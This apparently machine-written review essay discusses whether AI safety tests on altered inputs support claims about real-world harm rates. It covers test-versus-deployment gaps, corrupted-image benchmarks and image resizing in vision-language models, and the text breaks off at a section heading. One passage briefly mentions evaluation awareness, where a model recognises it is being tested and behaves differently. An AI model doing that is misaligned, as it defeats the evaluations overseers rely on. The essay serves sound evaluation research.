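# When AI safety tests run on altered inputs support claims about real-world behaviour

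## What a safety test claims, and how altered inputs come between test and use

Developers, government bodies and outside researchers run safety evaluations to find out whether, or how often, an AI system produces harmful output. The people who rely on these tests mostly care about the system in use, such as a chatbot that patients write to or a filter that checks pictures on a website. But evaluators seldom give a system exactly the same inputs as its users do. For example, SafetyBench is a collection of multiple-choice questions on safety topics. Its Chinese subset leaves out items with highly sensitive keywords and keeps only 300 questions in each of seven categories, because commercial model providers filter such requests and limit their number, as Kaur reports in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026). People who use a chatbot don't remove sensitive words from their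 questions or supply a list of answers to choose from.

Whether a score on such inputs is evidence about use is a question of validity, and the vocabulary for it comes from psychology and the social sciences. External validity is the degree to which a test result holds outside the test's conditions. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) gave a standard definition for causal findings, which are externally valid to the extent that they still hold when the subjects, setting, treatment and way of measuring change. *Validity in Music Information Research Experiments* (2023) gives the example of a medicine that lowers blood pressure in patients in Germany but may not in Mexico, where people eat, live and work differently.

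Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. A model might answer every multiple-choice question about poisons correctly and still write out a recipe when somebody asks for one. The questions would then have measured knowledge about safety rather than safe conduct. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, take internal validity to mean that the evidence and the design warrant the conclusion within the setting studied. A comparison of two models lacks internal validity if the evaluator also changes the system prompt (the standing instructions that a product puts in front of every conversation), because either change could explain the result. Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models*, instead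 use "internal validity" to mean accurate measurement, and they call external validity a major challenge because evaluators mostly work in controlled and somewhat artificial settings.

A test can be accurate for the conditions it covers and still mislead about real-world use. Mukundan and colleagues cite an experiment by Bean and colleagues (2026) with 1,298 participants and ten medical scenarios. The language models did well when tested alone, but participants using a model identified the relevant conditions less accurately than a control group using its usual resources, partly because they gave the model incomplete information.

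In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) apply the word "validity" to the claim somebody draws from a test. They quote the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl (1955): "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." In their example, a model's accuracy on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad is decent evidence that it can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but much weaker evidence that it reasons like a human expert. Similarly, a test with odd inputs can be good evidence for one claim about a product and worthless as evidence for another.

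### The deployed pipeline as the standard of comparison

A user's input usually passes through software before it reaches the model. The software may resize or compress a photograph, rewrite a question or add instructions. Input processing means everything that happens to an input before the model receives it. Tests have input processing too, and it often differs from the product's.

A safety test is realistic when it matches the deployment conditions, meaning the inputs, processing, settings and tools with which people actually use the system. An altered input can therefore be more realistic than the user's original. If a product shrinks every uploaded image to a small square before the model sees it, a test on images that the evaluator has shrunk in the same way matches use better than a test on the full-size originals. An outside evaluator may not know the deployment conditions, and they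 may change when the company updates the product.

Kaur makes a related point about harm rates, which people speak of as properties of the model. The rate an evaluator observes also depends on the procedure for provoking harm, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling of prompts. Changing any of these changes the rate, even when the model stays the same.

### Three gaps between the real rate and the test rate

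The difference between a test result and real use splits exactly into three parts. Let $P$ be the inputs that real users send and $Q$ the test items. Let $s$ be the processing in the product and $t$ the processing in the test. For a given input, $h(s)$ is the probability that the system does the harm of interest when the input arrives through $s$, and $m(t)$ is the probability that the scorer marks the response as harmful when the input arrives through $t$. Writing $E_P$ and $E_Q$ for averages over real inputs and over test items, the real rate is $E_P h(s)$ and the test rate is $E_Q m(t)$. Then:

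$$E_P h(s) - E_Q m(t) = [E_P h(s) - E_Q h(s)] + [E_Q h(s) - E_Q h(t)] + [E_Q h(t) - E_Q m(t)]$$

The middle terms cancel, so this holds for any test. The first bracket is the population gap, the error that arises because test items differ from what users send. The second is the processing gap, which arises because the same items are processed differently in the test and in use. The last is the scoring gap, which arises because the score does not match the harm of interest.

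In an invented example, a chatbot gives harmful advice in 1% of real conversations. The test uses difficult items, on which the product as deployed would give harmful advice 6% of the time. The test leaves out the product's system prompt, which in this case lowers the rate on the same items to 4%. The scorer is slightly too strict and marks 5% of responses as harmful. The population gap is 1 − 6 = −5 percentage points, the processing gap is 6 − 4 = +2, and the scoring gap is 4 − 5 = −1. They sum to −4, which is the real rate of 1% minus the test rate of 5%.

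If only the real rate changes, from 1% to 5%, the population gap becomes −1, the other two gaps stay the same, and the three sum to zero. The test rate then equals the real rate, even though the test has the wrong items, the wrong processing and a faulty scorer. If the evaluators then restore the system prompt, harm on the test items rises to 6% and the test rate, with the same over-strict scorer, rises to 7%. The test is now more faithful to real use, but its estimate is 2 percentage points too high. Agreement between a test and later experience is therefore weaker evidence of a good test than it looks, especially if someone plans to reuse the test on the next model, where the errors may no longer offset each other. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) found in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that errors from the test environment and errors from the choice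 of conversations can partly cancel in forecasts for an OpenAI model.

The processing gap is the easiest to measure, because an evaluator can run a paired test, which puts the same items through both kinds of processing. But a paired test on the items in $Q$ gives the processing gap only for those items. If shrinking an image mostly harms the reading of small print, and users send far more photographed documents than the test contains, shrinking will have a larger effect on real traffic than the effect measured in the paired test. The formula above counts the difference as part of the population gap. The split between the two gaps depends on whether the evaluator changes the processing or the population first. A careful evaluator would run the paired test on real inputs where possible.

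*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual scoring procedure, in which evaluators choose a risk, turn it into something observable and measure that. In the paper's example, misinformation, evaluators can count the false statements in a model's output, but whether a false statement deceives anyone depends on who reads it and how the product presents it. The size of the scoring gap therefore depends on how $h$ is defined. A good scorer can make the gap small if $h$ is "the response contains a false statement", but even a perfect fact-checker leaves a gap if $h$ is "a reader ends up believing something false".

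Splitting a score difference in this way has precedents. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) separates error caused by tuning models to a much-used test set from error caused by a new distribution of questions. In the social sciences, *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) summarises Egami and Hartman (2023) as distinguishing external validity over populations, contexts, treatments and outcomes. Populations correspond to the population gap and outcomes roughly to the scoring gap, while input processing falls somewhere between contexts and treatments.

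All three gaps are differences between averages, and a finite test yields only an estimate of an average. Kaur's list of what an inference from test to deployment requires therefore begins with sample size:

- Statistical sufficiency: the sample is large enough to separate a real difference from noise.
- Distributional validity: the test inputs represent the inputs in deployment.
- Structural generalisation: passing reflects a safety property that extends beyond the particular items, and not merely a habit of refusing certain phrasings.

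Processing has no separate entry here, but it can be included in distributional validity if "inputs" means whatever reaches the model. Kaur sets the scoring gap aside by holding the scoring rule fixed and defining the harm rate as the rate under that rule. Structural generalisation covers two reasons a model may do well on $Q$ that the formula does not separate from the rest of the population gap. Its developers may have trained it on similar items, or it may recognise that it is probably in a test. The second is called evaluation awareness, and it has become more common according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026).

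Kaur tested the distributional validity of AdvBench and HarmBench, two public sets of harmful requests, by comparing them with 9,089 real queries from a large collection of chatbot conversations. By two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Kaur notes that the conversations represent ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how close the benchmarks are to the messages of actual attackers, which the designers were trying to match.

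### Four kinds of claim and what each needs

People draw at least four kinds of claim from safety tests: that a failure exists, that its rate is below some bound, that one system is safer than another, and that the failure occurs at a given rate. Gaps between test and use matter much more for some of these claims than for others.

An existence claim needs only one altered input that makes the system fail and can arise in use, however rarely. The psychologist Douglas Mook similarly defended artificial laboratory experiments because they can show that something is possible, even if it rarely happens. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) exempt red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful output) from most of their criticism when its purpose is to supply an "existence proof". Kaur calculates that if a procedure would report a harmful output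 from an incapable model with probability $\varepsilon$, one reproduced finding multiplies the odds that the model is capable by $1/\varepsilon$, or by 20 when $\varepsilon$ is 5%. When the harm is rare, a test that finds no harmful output barely changes those odds. The requirement that the input can arise in use still excludes some results. An attack that hides a faint pattern in a photograph shows nothing about a product whose resizing always erases the pattern, though it does show something about the model inside.

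A claim that bounds the rate of harm, such as "harm occurs in at most 1% of uses", depends first on sample size. Zero harmful outputs in 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, gives a 95% upper bound of 0.57% by Kaur's calculation. That is informative for common harms but not for rare ones. A model with a true rate of one in 1,000 would still produce no harmful outputs on 520 prompts 59.4% of the time, and getting this down to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts. The bound also applies only to the test distribution $Q$. Kaur gives the example of a model whose harmful outputs all come from a region of inputs that the test almost never samples and users almost always send. The test finds no harm, yet nearly every real use is harmful. Without some assumption that links the deployment distribution $P$ to $Q$, a clean test puts no upper limit on harm in deployment.

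Bounds are easier to support than rates, however, because the linking assumption can be one-sided. The evaluator only has to show that the three gaps together do not exceed some positive amount, and can then add that amount to the test's upper bound. A stress test, which uses deliberately hard or rare inputs, can sometimes meet this condition. If its inputs are harder than what users send, the population gap is negative and the test overstates ordinary harm. But the inputs have to be harder for the system being tested, and inputs that look alarming to a person may be easy for a model trained to refuse them.

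*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that even when $P$ and $Q$ are identical, a test can miss failures that occur in use, because a deployed model often handles orders of magnitude more queries than any test contains. An AdvBench test that finds no harmful responses cannot rule out a rate of 0.57%, which would mean 5,700 harmful responses per million queries. When a single failure would be catastrophic, a bound on the average rate is probably the wrong requirement.

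A test with quite unrealistic inputs might rank two systems correctly while being far off on both rates. Subtracting the formula for system B from the formula for system A shows that the real difference between them equals the measured difference plus the difference between their gaps. Equal gaps cancel, however large they are, and the ranking is correct as long as the gaps differ by less than the scores do. Egami and Hartman draw much the same distinction between generalising the sign of an effect and generalising its size.

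Whether the gaps are in fact similar is an empirical matter, and using the same test for both systems does not guarantee it. Chouldechova and colleagues show this for scoring. If the true harm rate is $\alpha$, the expected score is

$$TPR \cdot \alpha + FPR \cdot (1-\alpha)$$

where $TPR$ is the share of harmful responses that the scorer marks as harmful and $FPR$ is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly marks. In their example two systems both have a true rate of 0.5, and the scorer is 80% accurate on each. One system gets a score of 0.46 and the other 0.60. Working backwards, this happens when the scorer marks 76% of harmful and 16% of harmless responses from one system, and 90% and 30% from the other. They also cite a real case, in which two automated scorers often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of the model Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error that was rare with other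 models. Population gaps can differ between systems in the same way. If system A fails on slang, system B fails on long documents and the test contains no slang, A will look better than it is.

The two scores must also measure the same quantity. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison of two attack methods with success rates of 89% and 31%. The experimenters scored the first method on the most promising of 392 responses to each prompt, but the second on a single response. A prompt that succeeds once in a hundred tries on average has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison does not establish which method is better. Comparing two systems also takes more prompts than bounding the harm rate of one. Kaur estimates that an 80% chance of detecting the difference between harm rates of 1% and 0.5% requires about 3,679 prompts per system, whereas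 299 prompts with no harmful responses are enough to support an upper bound of 1%.

A rate claim is the most demanding of the four because it requires all three gaps to be small, or to be estimated and corrected for. The scoring gap can be corrected by having experts re-mark a sample of responses to measure the scorer's two error rates, then solving the expression above for $\alpha$. In the example, (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) gives the true value, 0.5. A paired test measures the processing gap. The population gap is harder to estimate because it requires a sample of what users really send, which usually only the company that runs the product has.

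A test can also fail to support a claim about a rate because it counts results in the wrong unit. According to Kaur, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports that the model gave a response more harmful than a fixed refusal on four of 328 held-out prompts. This supports an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that produce such a response. But the testers drew five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number that were harmful. Readers therefore cannot calculate from the card the share of responses that are harmful, which is the rate that matters to users.

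### Whether there is a deployment distribution at all

The discussion so far has treated $P$ as fixed and possible to sample. This may be fair for a narrow product, but many researchers doubt it for a general chatbot, and their doubt applies to every claim that involves an average over real use.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, make the objection precise. People decide what to ask a model after seeing what it can do, so the distribution of questions depends on the model. They prove that, as a result, a model that is at least as good as another on every question can still do worse in use. For example, one model might answer only arithmetic correctly, while a second also answers multivariable calculus correctly but fails at single-variable calculus. A user may see that the first is good only for arithmetic and use it for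 nothing else, but trust the second with all of mathematics, including the part where it fails. The second model then makes more errors in use. They also collected 18,972 examples of how people generalise from one answer to the next question, and concluded that where mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 can do worse than less capable ones on the questions people choose to give them.

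In the terms used above, $P$ becomes $P_A$ for one system and $P_B$ for another. This makes comparisons especially awkward, because the two population gaps now differ for a reason that no choice of common test items can remove. The evidence is limited because respondents judged hypothetical models after seeing a single answer, and people who use a system daily presumably learn where it fails. These limits do not affect the theoretical point. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly argues that the target distribution for such models is never permanently settled, and that the task is more like monitoring a changing system than certifying a fixed one.

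Mukundan and colleagues accept most of this. They argue that although one can always write down a probability distribution over possible inputs, future conversations may not follow it, because they depend on users' choices, the model's own replies and the design of the interface. They conclude that evaluators must say which population or process of interaction a test represents, and why it is the right one for the intended use. A bounded workflow may support a claim about rates. For other settings, they recommend testing scenarios over a range of plausible environments and making narrower claims.

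The demand is old. According to the Brunswik Society (2022), the psychologist Egon Brunswik complained that his colleagues carefully sampled the people in their experiments but then generalised freely from whatever stimuli they happened to use.

This reply seems right. The harm rate in English-language conversations with this product in March has a definite value, even though "the harm rate in deployment" may not have one for an open-ended system. Those conversations are a finite set, and anyone with access can sample them. The uncertain step is inferring April's rate from March's, or the rate among the new model's users from the rate among the old model's, and it helps to state that step separately.

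The objection does not affect existence claims, because they involve no average. Some bounds also hold despite it. If the harm rate is at most 1% within every category of use, it is at most 1% for any mixture of those categories. Using Kaur's figure of 299 clean prompts per category, twenty categories would take 5,980 prompts, which is nearly three times the size of the largest suite Kaur reviewed but feasible for a company. This approach still requires the prompts in each category to resemble what users send in that category, after the same processing.

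## Artificially corrupted photographs as a stand-in for real-world change

A filter that checks uploaded pictures will receive many that are blurry, dark or heavily compressed. Collecting and labelling enough bad photographs for a test is expensive, so researchers usually take clean ones and damage them with software. This is meant to make the test more like real use, but researchers have disagreed since about 2019 over whether it does. Most of the evidence concerns image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to a category, so the failures are wrong labels rather than harmful replies. The evidence is still useful for safety testing because researchers have run many models on both artificially damaged and real photographs and can compare the results.

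### Damaged photographs and new photographs

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, each with a label from a list of 1,000 categories, and it long served as the standard test of image classifiers. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 kinds of damage to its test photographs and called the result ImageNet-C. The damage falls into four groups:

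- noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse noise)
- blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom)
- weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness)
- digital changes (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression)

Each kind of corruption comes at five severities, which makes 75 versions of the test set. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to test how well classifiers perform on unfamiliar corruptions, so they discouraged researchers from training on these.

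The score compares a classifier with AlexNet, an early neural network. If $E_{s,c}^f$ is the share of images that classifier $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its corruption error is

$$CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^5 E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^5 E_{s,c}^{AlexNet}}$$

expressed as a percentage. ResNet-50, a widely used later network, mislabels about 61% of the defocused images and has a corruption error of 75 for defocus, so AlexNet must mislabel about 81% of them. The average over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, which is 76.7 for ResNet-50. On undamaged photographs ResNet-50 is wrong 23.9% of the time and AlexNet 43.5%, a ratio of 55%. The newer network had therefore improved much less on damaged pictures than on clean ones.

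Hendrycks and Dietterich define their target as a classifier's average accuracy over corruptions, weighted by roughly how often each occurs in the real world. But their score, the mean corruption error, gives all 15 corruption types the same weight, although JPEG compression is surely more common in real photographs than frosted glass. Even if every corruption were simulated perfectly, the score would not estimate how often a classifier fails in use.

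Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, left the pixels alone and collected new photographs instead. They searched Flickr, the photo-sharing site that ImageNet's makers had used, for pictures from a similar period, paid online workers to confirm the labels, and kept 10,000. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models hardly changed. The best one went from 82.9% to 72.2% and slipped to third place. Over the whole set of models, a straight line described the relationship well:

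$$acc_{new} = 1.11 \cdot acc_{orig} - 20.2$$

Recht and colleagues think the new photographs were slightly harder because of small differences in how the workers chose them. They made two further test sets from the same pool, and average accuracy on the set with the images workers had selected most often was about 2 points higher than on the original test. Average accuracy differed by 14 points between the hardest and easiest sets, although all the sets contained correctly labelled photographs from Flickr. Testing on unaltered photographs therefore doesn't guarantee a correct rate either, since no product receives exactly the sample in the re-collected set.

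### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, asked whether doing well on synthetic tests predicted doing well on natural ones. They tested 204 models under 213 conditions. The synthetic conditions included 38 kinds of corruption, as well as adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes computed to fool a particular model. The natural conditions used seven sets of unmodified images, including the re-collected ImageNet photographs, pictures of household objects in unusual settings, and neighbouring video frames.

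A more accurate model tends to do better on everything, so Taori and colleagues wanted a measure that removes this advantage. They fitted a line to 78 ordinary models, predicting accuracy on the shifted photographs from accuracy on the standard ones. A model's effective robustness is its actual accuracy on the shifted photographs minus the accuracy the line predicts:

$$\rho(f) = acc_2(f) - \beta(acc_1(f))$$

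Here $acc_1$ is accuracy on the standard test, $acc_2$ is accuracy on the shifted one and $\beta$ is the fitted line. Taori and colleagues fitted the line after converting each accuracy $p$ to $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which keeps predictions between 0 and 100%, but the simpler line from Recht and colleagues is enough for an example. Suppose model A scores 76% on the original photographs and 66% on the new ones. The line predicts 1.11 × 76 − 20.2 = 64.2% on the new ones, so A's effective robustness is +1.8 points. Model B scores 80% and 68%. The line predicts 68.6%, so B's effective robustness is −0.6 points.

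B is still the better choice for the new photographs because it is right more often. Effective robustness instead measures whether some feature of a model helps with the shift beyond making the model more accurate in general. A model can have high effective robustness and still be less accurate than the alternatives. Models trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one of the video tests, but ResNet-50 models with this training were on average 8.5 points less accurate there than the same network without it.

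Taori and colleagues found that average accuracy on corrupted images barely predicted effective robustness on the re-collected photographs. The correlation was 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation between models. For adversarial attacks, it was −0.05. Some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, were better predictors, but models trained on them showed no substantial effective robustness on re-collected test sets. Only training on larger and more varied data helped across several natural shifts, and it did not help reliably. One network trained on 11,000 categories gained 2.1 points, while another trained on 300 million images lost 0.23.

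The correlation of 0.24 is easy to over-read because effective robustness on the re-collected photographs varied by only a couple of points among accurate models, and with 10,000 images the sampling error on each accuracy is up to about one point. No test could predict such small differences well. Standard accuracy alone also predicted accuracy on the re-collected set almost perfectly, so a corruption score could improve the prediction very little. The low correlation therefore doesn't mean that models with good ImageNet-C scores do badly on new photographs.

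### Where the gains carried over

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, replied to an earlier version of this work. They objected to drawing a general conclusion from the re-collected photographs, and noted that Engstrom and colleagues had put the drop on that set at only 3.6% after correcting for statistical biases in its construction. They then assembled four new test sets, each with a different real change:

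- 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr
- 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of ImageNet objects
- shopfronts from Google StreetView, sorted by country, year and camera
- photographs of clothing, sorted by size, viewpoint, zoom and how much of the garment is hidden

Hendrycks and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on artificially altered pictures, using several methods, to test whether improvements on ImageNet-C carry over to these real-world changes. AugMix mixes simple edits, such as shifting the picture or reducing its number of colours. DeepAugment passes each training picture through a second network whose workings they had deliberately disturbed. Neither method uses the corruptions in ImageNet-C. The table gives the percentage of pictures labelled wrongly.

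| Test images | ResNet-50 | With AugMix | With DeepAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial blur (ImageNet-C) | 65 | 54 | 55 |
| Real blurry photographs | 58.7 | 54.4 | 54.2 |
| Artistic renditions | 63.9 | 58.9 | 57.8 |
| Shopfronts, same countries as in training | 27.2 | 26.6 | 30.5 |
| Shopfronts in France | 56.7 | 55.4 | 59.1 |

The gains on artificial blur carried over to real blur, though they were smaller there, and also to the artistic renditions. With both methods together, the error on renditions fell to 53.2%. The error of every version roughly doubled on French shopfronts, and neither method reduced it much. An earlier year or an older camera made little difference to the shopfront results. On the clothing photographs, the two methods raised the score under shift by one or two points, about as much as they raised it on ordinary clothing photographs, so there was no sign of added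 robustness.

Taori and colleagues partly accepted this in the later version of their paper. By their measure, AugMix combined with DeepAugment has an effective robustness of 11.2 points on the renditions. They still held that such gains are the exception on natural shifts.

### Why both results can hold

The two groups mostly tested different real-world changes. The photographs that Recht and colleagues collected are not unusually blurry or noisy, so a classifier that has learned to handle blur has no particular advantage on them, though it does on the blurry Flickr photographs.

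Artistic renditions are an apparent counterexample, because training on altered pictures helps classifiers recognise them even though none of the corruptions in ImageNet-C turns a photograph into embroidery. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute this gain to texture. Classifiers trained on ImageNet rely heavily on surface texture, and a toy or an embroidery of a dog keeps the dog's shape but loses its fur. Training on pictures with disturbed textures pushes the classifier towards other cues, which helps with both blur and artworks. This explanation does not cover new styles of object whose shape and design change as well. Shopfronts in France, for example, have different architecture from those in the training countries, and filtering a picture of an American pharmacy will not produce a French one.

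A corruption test therefore seems to predict performance under a real change when both take away the same visual cue, but people cannot reliably judge this by looking. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tests models that label every pixel of a street scene, as a self-driving car might need. It compares their scores on clear photographs artificially damaged in 15 ways, all at the middle severity, with their scores on photographs of similar streets in real snow, fog, rain and darkness. Artificial snow looks unlike real snow, but the correlation between scores on the two was 0.867. For fog it was only 0.349. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, with a correlation of 0.680. Scores under the brightness corruption had a correlation of 0.270 with scores on real night scenes,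 which also contain headlights, street lamps and deep shadow.

Averaged over all the corruptions, the correlation with real conditions was 0.759, and Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that researchers need not photograph real bad weather. This conclusion is too strong. They correlate raw scores, so part of the correlation presumably arises because better models do better everywhere, an effect that effective robustness was designed to remove. A developer whose cars drive in fog would also learn little from the average.

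One alternative is to degrade the pictures with a real camera. *ImageNet-ES*, the dataset behind *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024), contains 202,000 photographs of 2,000 existing pictures, taken under varied light and camera settings. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) reports that the camera photographed the pictures on a monitor, and that a 2025 successor used prints under six kinds of lighting. The noise and exposure errors are real, but the scenes still come from existing pictures, so this approach doesn't test changes in what the scenes contain, such as French shopfronts.

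### Models that have already seen the damage

Current models learn from pictures gathered across the web, many of which are blurry or compressed. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that ImageNet-C no longer shows whether such models can handle unfamiliar damage, because the models have probably seen most of its types of damage in training. They easily found pictures with similar damage in LAION, a large web collection. By a standard measure of distance between sets of images, ImageNet-C was also closer to LAION (about 40) than their new test set was (about 70).

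The same problem had already come up with artworks. Training a network first on about a billion Instagram pictures cut its error on the renditions from 57.5% to 24.2%, but Hendrycks and colleagues could not tell whether the network had become more robust or had just trained on many drawings.

LAION-C, the new test set, uses six distortions that are very rare even on the web, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or cutting it into bent vertical lines. It separates models far better than the older tests. Among nine models trained on LAION, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 27%, compared with an average of about 10% on other common tests of this kind. Li and colleagues also tested 19 people in a laboratory and found that the best models matched or beat the best person.

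The criticism of ImageNet-C matters less, however, when the question is how well a model will work for users. A model that classifies blurry photographs well because it was trained on millions of them will still be useful to people who send it blurry photographs. Prior exposure damages the construct validity of ImageNet-C as a test of generalisation to unfamiliar images, but may not affect its external validity for ordinary blur. LAION-C tests generalisation better because its distortions almost never appear in the pictures users send, but for the same reason it is less informative about ordinary use.

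### Vision-language models

Researchers now run corruption tests on vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tests 11 models from four families in 133 settings: 42 corruptions at three severities each, plus seven transformations that are either on or off. Its questions come from two existing collections, one that depends more on what is visible and one that depends more on reasoning. According to *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), an earlier benchmark with 14 corruptions found only a weak correlation between these models' robustness and their accuracy, so a developer cannot assume that the most accurate model is also the most robust.

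Accuracy may also be too coarse a score, because it can hide changes in individual answers. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 models on multiple-choice questions under 19 corruptions and found that mild damage sometimes raised accuracy. Some of the improvement came from unstable switches from wrong answers to right ones. If slight blur makes seven wrong answers in a hundred right and five right answers wrong, accuracy rises by two points although twelve answers have changed. The study is a stress test that shows how answers change, but it used questions on which corruption was known to alter the models' predictions, so the share of answers that change would probably be lower on ordinary questions.

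In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) studied photographs of household products taken by blind and low-vision people. Sighted people could recognise the products in the paper's example pictures, but blur, poor framing and rotation made them difficult for vision-language models. Several of these pictures had all three problems. ImageNet-C includes blur but not poor framing or rotation, and it applies only one kind of damage to each image, apart from light JPEG compression when the files are saved. A comparison like the one for street scenes would run the same vision-language models on artificial and real damage and correlate the results. Such comparisons seem to be scarce, so the older findings on classifiers are still the best guide, but they may not hold for vision-language models, which are trained very differently.

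### Which claims survive

Tests on artificially corrupted photographs can show that a kind of failure is possible when the corruption resembles damage that cameras and users produce. If a model misreads a label that has been artificially defocused, that is good evidence that blur can cause misreadings, and the photographs from blind users suggest that this happens in practice. A failure on one of LAION-C's mosaics shows something about the model but very little about any product.

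Comparisons between models carry over to real photographs when the artificial corruption matches the real change. Hendrycks and colleagues tested nine versions of ResNet-50 on artificial and real blur and found almost identical rankings. Only models adjacent in the ranking swapped places, and their error on real blur differed by 0.2 points, which is well within chance for 1,000 photographs. The size of the differences does not carry over, though. Combining AugMix and DeepAugment reduced error by 20 points on artificial blur and by 7 on real blur. Ranking models by average corruption score is also little help in identifying which ones do better on new, undamaged photographs than their standard accuracy predicts.

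The error rate on artificially corrupted images can't be taken as the real-world error rate, and treating it as an upper bound is risky too. Plain ResNet-50 was wrong on 65% of the artificially blurred images and 58.7% of the really blurry ones, so the artificial test looked like a safe overestimate. But the version with both kinds of extra training was wrong on 45% of the artificial images and 51.7% of the real ones, so the artificial test was too optimistic. Part of the discrepancy may come from the photographs themselves, since the real set covers only 100 of the 1,000 categories. The error rate also depends on how severe the test's designer makes the corruption. Agnihotri and colleagues used the middle setting because the weakest was too weak and the strongest too strong for their task, which is sensible for comparing models but doesn't show how bad the weather usually is. To turn a corruption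 score into a real-world error rate, a developer would have to measure how often and how badly users' photographs are blurred, and would then have real photographs to test on.

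## Shrunken images in tests of vision-language models

The damage described in the last section happens before anyone uploads a photograph. A sharp photograph can also lose detail after upload, because the software that prepares images for a vision-language model shrinks large ones to reduce the computation needed to process them. Evaluators shrink images too, sometimes to a size chosen for convenience. Almost all the research on shrunken images measures whether models answer questions correctly. Only one of the studies below examines refusals, so drawing conclusions about safety from the others requires further argument.

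### From photograph to tokens

An image typically goes through four steps on its way into the model:

1. Resizing: the software checks the image against a limit and, if it is too large, reduces its width and height in proportion.
2. Resampling: the software works out the colours of the new, fewer pixels from the old ones. If the longer side goes from 4,000 pixels to 1,000, each new pixel stands for a block of 16 old ones.
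3. Padding or tiling: some systems add blank pixels at the edges so that the image fits a grid. Others cut it into tiles and process each one separately, often with a small copy of the whole.
4. Division into patches: the model's vision component cuts what it receives into small squares and turns them into tokens, the units in which a language model processes its input.

Shrinking an image from 4,000 pixels across to 1,000 reduces a letter 20 pixels tall to 5. A capital E needs at least five rows of pixels for its three bars and two gaps, so at this size a slight misalignment with the new pixels blurs the bars together. Resampling can also change what text a model reads in an image.

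The limits differ between companies. Anthropic shrinks images for Claude 4.7 and later models until the longer side is at most 2,576 pixels and the image fits in 4,784 tokens. For its other models, the limits are 1,568 pixels and 1,568 tokens. Each token covers 28 by 28 pixels, and Anthropic pads the right and bottom edges to the next multiple of 28, so an image of 924 by 1,307 pixels becomes 924 by 1,316. For its Gemini 3 models, Google instead sets the number of tokens per image at roughly 280, 560, 1,120 or 2,240, with 1,120 as the default.

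OpenAI lets developers choose an image's level of detail, and rejects any image that still needs more than 30,000 patches after resizing. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives the example of a 6,000 by 6,000 pixel image sent to GPT-5.6. The service rejects the image at the "original" level, where it needs 35,344 patches, but accepts it at the "high" level after shrinking it to 2,500 patches.

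Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, worked out the rules for seven models and checked them against the token counts the services reported. The table applies their results to a 4,000 by 3,000 pixel photograph containing a 20-pixel letter. The Gemini figures are estimates, because Google doesn't publish how many pixels a token covers.

| Model and setting | Longer side received (pixels) | Height of the letter (pixels) |
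|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, current limit | 2,212 | 11.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, older limit | 1,270 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, default | about 2,300 | about 11.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | about 1,300 | about 6.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, default | 4,000 | 20 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, high | 1,824 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, default | 4,000 | 20 |

The setting names are a poor guide to image size, since OpenAI's "high" gives Sol a much smaller image than the default does. The limits also change. An older page of Anthropic's documentation lists 1,568 pixels and about 1,600 tokens as the only limit, and newer Claude models accept roughly three times as many tokens. These rules cover only developer interfaces, and an app built on one may shrink or crop the photograph before sending it.

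Before vision-language models were common, researchers knew that resizing images could distort results. Lin, Luo and colleagues (2026) cite two examples in *Reading Right, Answering Wrong*. FixRes (2019) dealt with differences in the apparent size of objects between training and testing, and Clean-FID (2022) showed that resizing and compression can alter the scores of image generators.

### How small is too small

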